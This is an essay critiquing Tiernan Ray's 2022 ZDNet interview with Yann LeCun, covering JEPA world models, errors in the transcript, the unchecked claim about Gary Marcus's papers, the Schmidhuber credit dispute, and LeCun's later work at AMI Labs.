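LeCun's proposal centres on a world model, a program that takes the current state of the world and a possible action and predicts the next state. He explained to Ray how this helps with planning, using the example of rocket engineers around 1960. They would simulate a sequence of thrusts, measure how far the rocket would end up from its target, and adjust the thrusts to shrink the distance. Those engineers already had equations for the rocket, whereas LeCun wants machines to learn their own models, largely from video.

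Video is much harder to predict than text. A language model can give every word in the dictionary a probability of coming next, but nobody knows how to do that for every possible video frame. Most of the detail isn't worth predicting anyway. A self-driving car has to anticipate a child running after a ball, but it can ignore the leaves moving on the trees and the ripples on a pond.

LeCun's alternative is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. It turns each piece of video into a compact numerical description, then uses the description of one piece to predict the description of the next. Training favours descriptions that are easy to predict, so the system can omit unpredictable details such as the leaves. Training must also favour informative descriptions, because otherwise the system could make perfect predictions by giving every video the same useless description.

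Some researchers believed they could reach human-level AI just by making language models bigger and training them on more data. LeCun told Ray that scaling was "necessary, but not sufficient", but said only that the models themselves "may be a component of a future intelligent system". Ray's summary blurs this difference by applying "necessary but not sufficient" to the projects of LeCun's peers, including large language models, when someone can believe that intelligent machines will need enormous neural networks without believing they will need a language model.

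### Preparation and transcript

Ray had interviewed LeCun about the same ideas six months earlier, for the ZDNet article *Meta's AI luminary LeCun explores deep learning's energy frontier*. LeCun mentioned then that he was preparing "a long paper". By September Ray had read it, and he asked about particular choices, such as why LeCun cited a 1943 book by the psychologist Kenneth Craik and a 1969 textbook on optimal control. LeCun's explanation of the rocket was part of his answer.

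Ray also explained JEPA back to LeCun in his own words, suggesting that a pigeon in a tree might be an irrelevant detail. LeCun said "Right" and explained how the system selects what to drop. An interviewer who restates an idea this way risks looking foolish, but he exposes any misunderstanding before he writes the summary.

The summary applies LeCun's phrase "a complete failure" to predicting the next frame of a video, but in the transcript he says it about training systems on images by having them fill in missing parts. He goes on to make a similar complaint about video, so Ray didn't misrepresent his general view. But the claim about images was more open to challenge. Ray didn't ask about the good results that Meta's own researchers had reported in 2021 from hiding most of an image and training a network to reconstruct it.

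Ray calls the transcript "lightly edited", and some errors remain. LeCun appears to say that people who believe in scaling "petrify" everything, but he almost certainly said "patchify", which means cutting an image into small squares that a model can treat like words. The March transcript has a worse error, in a passage where LeCun describes a system that assigns low "energy" to two pieces of video that belong together and high energy to two that don't. As printed, he pushes the energy up for incompatible pairs and then down for incompatible pairs. The second "incompatible" should be "compatible", and the mistake could easily confuse a reader new to the subject.

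### Where Ray presses

Ray put the industry's case to LeCun. He said companies were spending heavily on self-driving cars without worrying about common sense, and that they would "scale, scale, scale, scale, because that crank really works". LeCun complained that there were "like, five questions there", but he answered the main one. He said bigger networks do get better, but he compared the field to someone who has built a ladder and wants to go to the moon.

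Ray then asked whether LeCun meant that "it's not okay to just keep going along that path". LeCun conceded that it was "entirely possible" that engineers would build fully self-driving cars that lacked common sense, by mapping the whole world and writing special rules for unusual situations. He expected such cars to be brittle and thought a better approach would eventually replace them. Without Ray's second question, readers could have thought that LeCun considered the cars impossible.

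After LeCun said that nobody knows how to measure the information in JEPA's descriptions, Ray asked another good question that sounded naive: "Isn't it all solved by Shannon?" Claude Shannon's formula for entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, measures information from the probability p of each possible symbol. A fair coin gives one bit per toss, while a coin that lands heads 99% of the time gives about 0.08 bits. LeCun replied that nobody knows p for video. Estimating it would take a system that can already predict video, which is what he was trying to build.

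Researchers therefore use approximations, and LeCun explained how one of his own can fail. It treats two numbers in a description as separate pieces of information if they aren't correlated. But if all the pairs of numbers, plotted on a graph, fall on a spiral, they may show no correlation even though a single number, the position along the spiral, determines both. The system then seems to have captured twice as much information as it has.

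Ray was less demanding about evidence for LeCun's whole programme. Near the end he asked, "how do you benchmark this thing?" LeCun suggested training it to play Atari games, and Ray thanked him for his time. DeepMind's programs already played Atari games very well using reinforcement learning, a method LeCun dismissed as the "cherry on the cake", so a high score wouldn't have shown that LeCun's approach could go further.

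In March, Ray had questioned LeCun harder about his theory that consciousness exists because the brain has only one world model. He asked whether this was conjecture and "what would count as evidence in this case", and LeCun admitted it was a "crazy idea". Ray never asked what a language model would have to do to change LeCun's mind.

### Marcus's papers

Gary Marcus, a psychologist and professor emeritus at New York University, where LeCun also teaches, had criticised deep learning for years. LeCun told Ray that Marcus had "never contributed anything to AI" and had "never written a peer-reviewed paper on AI". The claim about papers is false, though the other is a matter of opinion.

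Directly below the claim, Ray added a list of five papers that Marcus had emailed to ZDNET. Two had appeared in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*, and either would have disproved the claim. One was about how people reason about containers, and how they know, for instance, that water will spill from a cup with holes in it. Marcus wrote it with Ernest Davis, who works in LeCun's department.

ZDNET posted the correction immediately, as Marcus (2022) acknowledged in *How New are Yann LeCun's "New" Ideas?*, a furious response published the day after the interview. The correction sits beside the claim in the transcript, so readers there can't easily miss it. But many people will read only Ray's summary higher up, which still quotes "he has never contributed anything to AI" with no reply next to it. A general note at the top says only that the article includes rebuttals.

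Ray should have checked the claim before publishing. A search for Marcus's name would have turned up the papers in minutes. Ray was already using square brackets in the transcript to explain technical terms, and he could have added the correction the same way, so that readers saw it alongside the false claim. The correction would also have come from ZDNET instead of from Marcus, whom LeCun had insulted.

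Ray accepted this when he interviewed Marcus the following month for *AI critic Gary Marcus* (2022). "I apologize for not fact-checking it," he said, and left the apology in the published transcript. Marcus attributed the lapse to LeCun's authority, since people tend to believe a Turing Award winner.

In the second interview, Marcus said he and LeCun agreed that scaling alone wasn't enough and that machines needed models of the world. When Ray asked where they differed, Marcus said he wanted AI to use explicit symbols, as in logic, and to have more structure built in before it learns anything. He thought it ironic that LeCun disliked built-in structure, because LeCun's famous image networks depend on it. Their design assumes that an object looks the same wherever it appears in a picture.

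### Schmidhuber's claim to the ideas

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks, had complained on OpenReview that LeCun's paper repeated older work without citing it. When Ray brought this up himself, LeCun accused Schmidhuber of "flag-planting", meaning claiming credit for ideas without doing experiments to show they work. Ray replied, "Don't believe everything you hear on social media." LeCun had mentioned social networks, but Ray had asked about comments on a research site, and Ray's reply made it sound as if he had taken LeCun's side.

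Printing both sides was the right approach because nobody could have settled this dispute with a quick search. In his best reply, Schmidhuber showed that LeCun had exaggerated his views on credit. LeCun said that Schmidhuber wanted all the credit to go to whoever had an idea first. Schmidhuber quoted his earlier writing, in which he said that an inventor should get credit for inventing a method and a populariser for popularising it.

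Schmidhuber's other reply is harder to judge. LeCun had told Ray that he claimed no priority on "most" of the paper, and Schmidhuber objected that LeCun had listed his "main original contributions". Both can be true, since LeCun had also said that a couple of the ideas might be new. Schmidhuber supported his case with codes such as AC90 and HRL1, which mean little without his bibliography. Still, Ray gave readers much more of Schmidhuber's argument than VentureBeat did in *Yann LeCun's vision for creating autonomous machines*, to which the editors added one sentence saying that LeCun's work touched on Schmidhuber's.

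LeCun and Schmidhuber were still arguing in 2026. In March, Schmidhuber wrote that JEPA was "essentially identical" to a system he had published in 1992. *The Eighty-Year Argument*, a history of the quarrel by the blogger DeSegur, largely accepts the comparison and notes that Schmidhuber had tried his system on a small vision task. The charge that he had no experiments is therefore unfair in that case, though LeCun had also told Ray that solving a toy problem is far from solving a real one. In April, LeCun wrote that ideas are "a dime a dozen".

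### "True intelligence"

The headline attributed to LeCun the view that "Most of today's AI approaches will never lead to true intelligence". Adam Ford, who writes about AI, objected to the term "true intelligence". His objection is a fair criticism of the headline but not of the interview, because the term appears nowhere else in the article. Ray's summary refers to "human-level intelligence", and LeCun talks about human-level or animal-level abilities, with a cat's common sense as a first target. Researchers can at least try to compare a machine with a cat, but there is no such standard for "true" intelligence, so a sceptic can always say that a machine falls short of it.

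The rest of the headline is a reasonable paraphrase, since LeCun did say there was "no way" his ladder would reach the moon. But a name followed by a colon looks like a quotation, and Marcus pointed out that it wasn't one. A story from the Indian news agency IANS, published in Lokmat Times as *Most of today's AI will never lead to true human intelligence* (2022), reported that LeCun "has said" the words. It also ran two of Ray's quotations together, which made LeCun seem to believe that AI would "somehow" emerge from gigantic models. Ray had made clear that LeCun was describing what other people believed.

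Ray also used the word "intelligence" loosely when he interviewed Marcus. He told Marcus that Marcus and LeCun were both saying that deep learning was "not even a beginning of intelligence", which is harsher than anything LeCun had said in September. Marcus wouldn't argue over the word and said that even a calculator might count as intelligent under some definitions. He cared whether a machine could take on an unfamiliar problem after a short explanation, as a student intern can.

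Ray called LeCun's criticisms "startling" but didn't say whether he agreed with them.

### LeCun since leaving Meta

LeCun left Meta in late 2025 after about twelve years as its chief AI scientist. He founded AMI Labs to build world models for uses such as robotics and factories, and the company has raised $1.03 billion, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026).

LeCun's language has become blunter. New Savanna (2026), a blog, quotes him telling The New York Times in January that language models won't lead to superintelligence "or even human-level intelligence", and that he had always said so. Ray's interview supports that claim as far back as September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Marcus disputes that LeCun was an early critic, and says in *The False Glorification of Yann LeCun* that LeCun mocked his doubts about scaling in 2022.

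LeCun hasn't given up on language models completely. *LLM-JEPA* (Huang, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) adapts his method to train them, which fits his remark to Ray that they might be one component of an intelligent system. He now also makes an exception for coding and mathematics, where he thinks manipulating symbols is most of the reasoning. Gamble reported this in *AI for the Real World* after interviewing LeCun for an investment firm with a stake in AMI Labs. LeCun mentioned no such exception to Ray in 2022. Now that AI can do original mathematics, the exception covers much of what people usually mean by reasoning.

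In October 2026 LeCun told an audience in Seoul that the next breakthrough would come from world models. According to 凤凰网's *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Korea Herald report, part of his evidence was that nobody has built a fully self-driving car, although a teenager learns to drive in a few hours. The comparison shows how much more practice machines need. But LeCun had told Ray that engineers might well build such a car without giving it common sense, so building one wouldn't prove him wrong.
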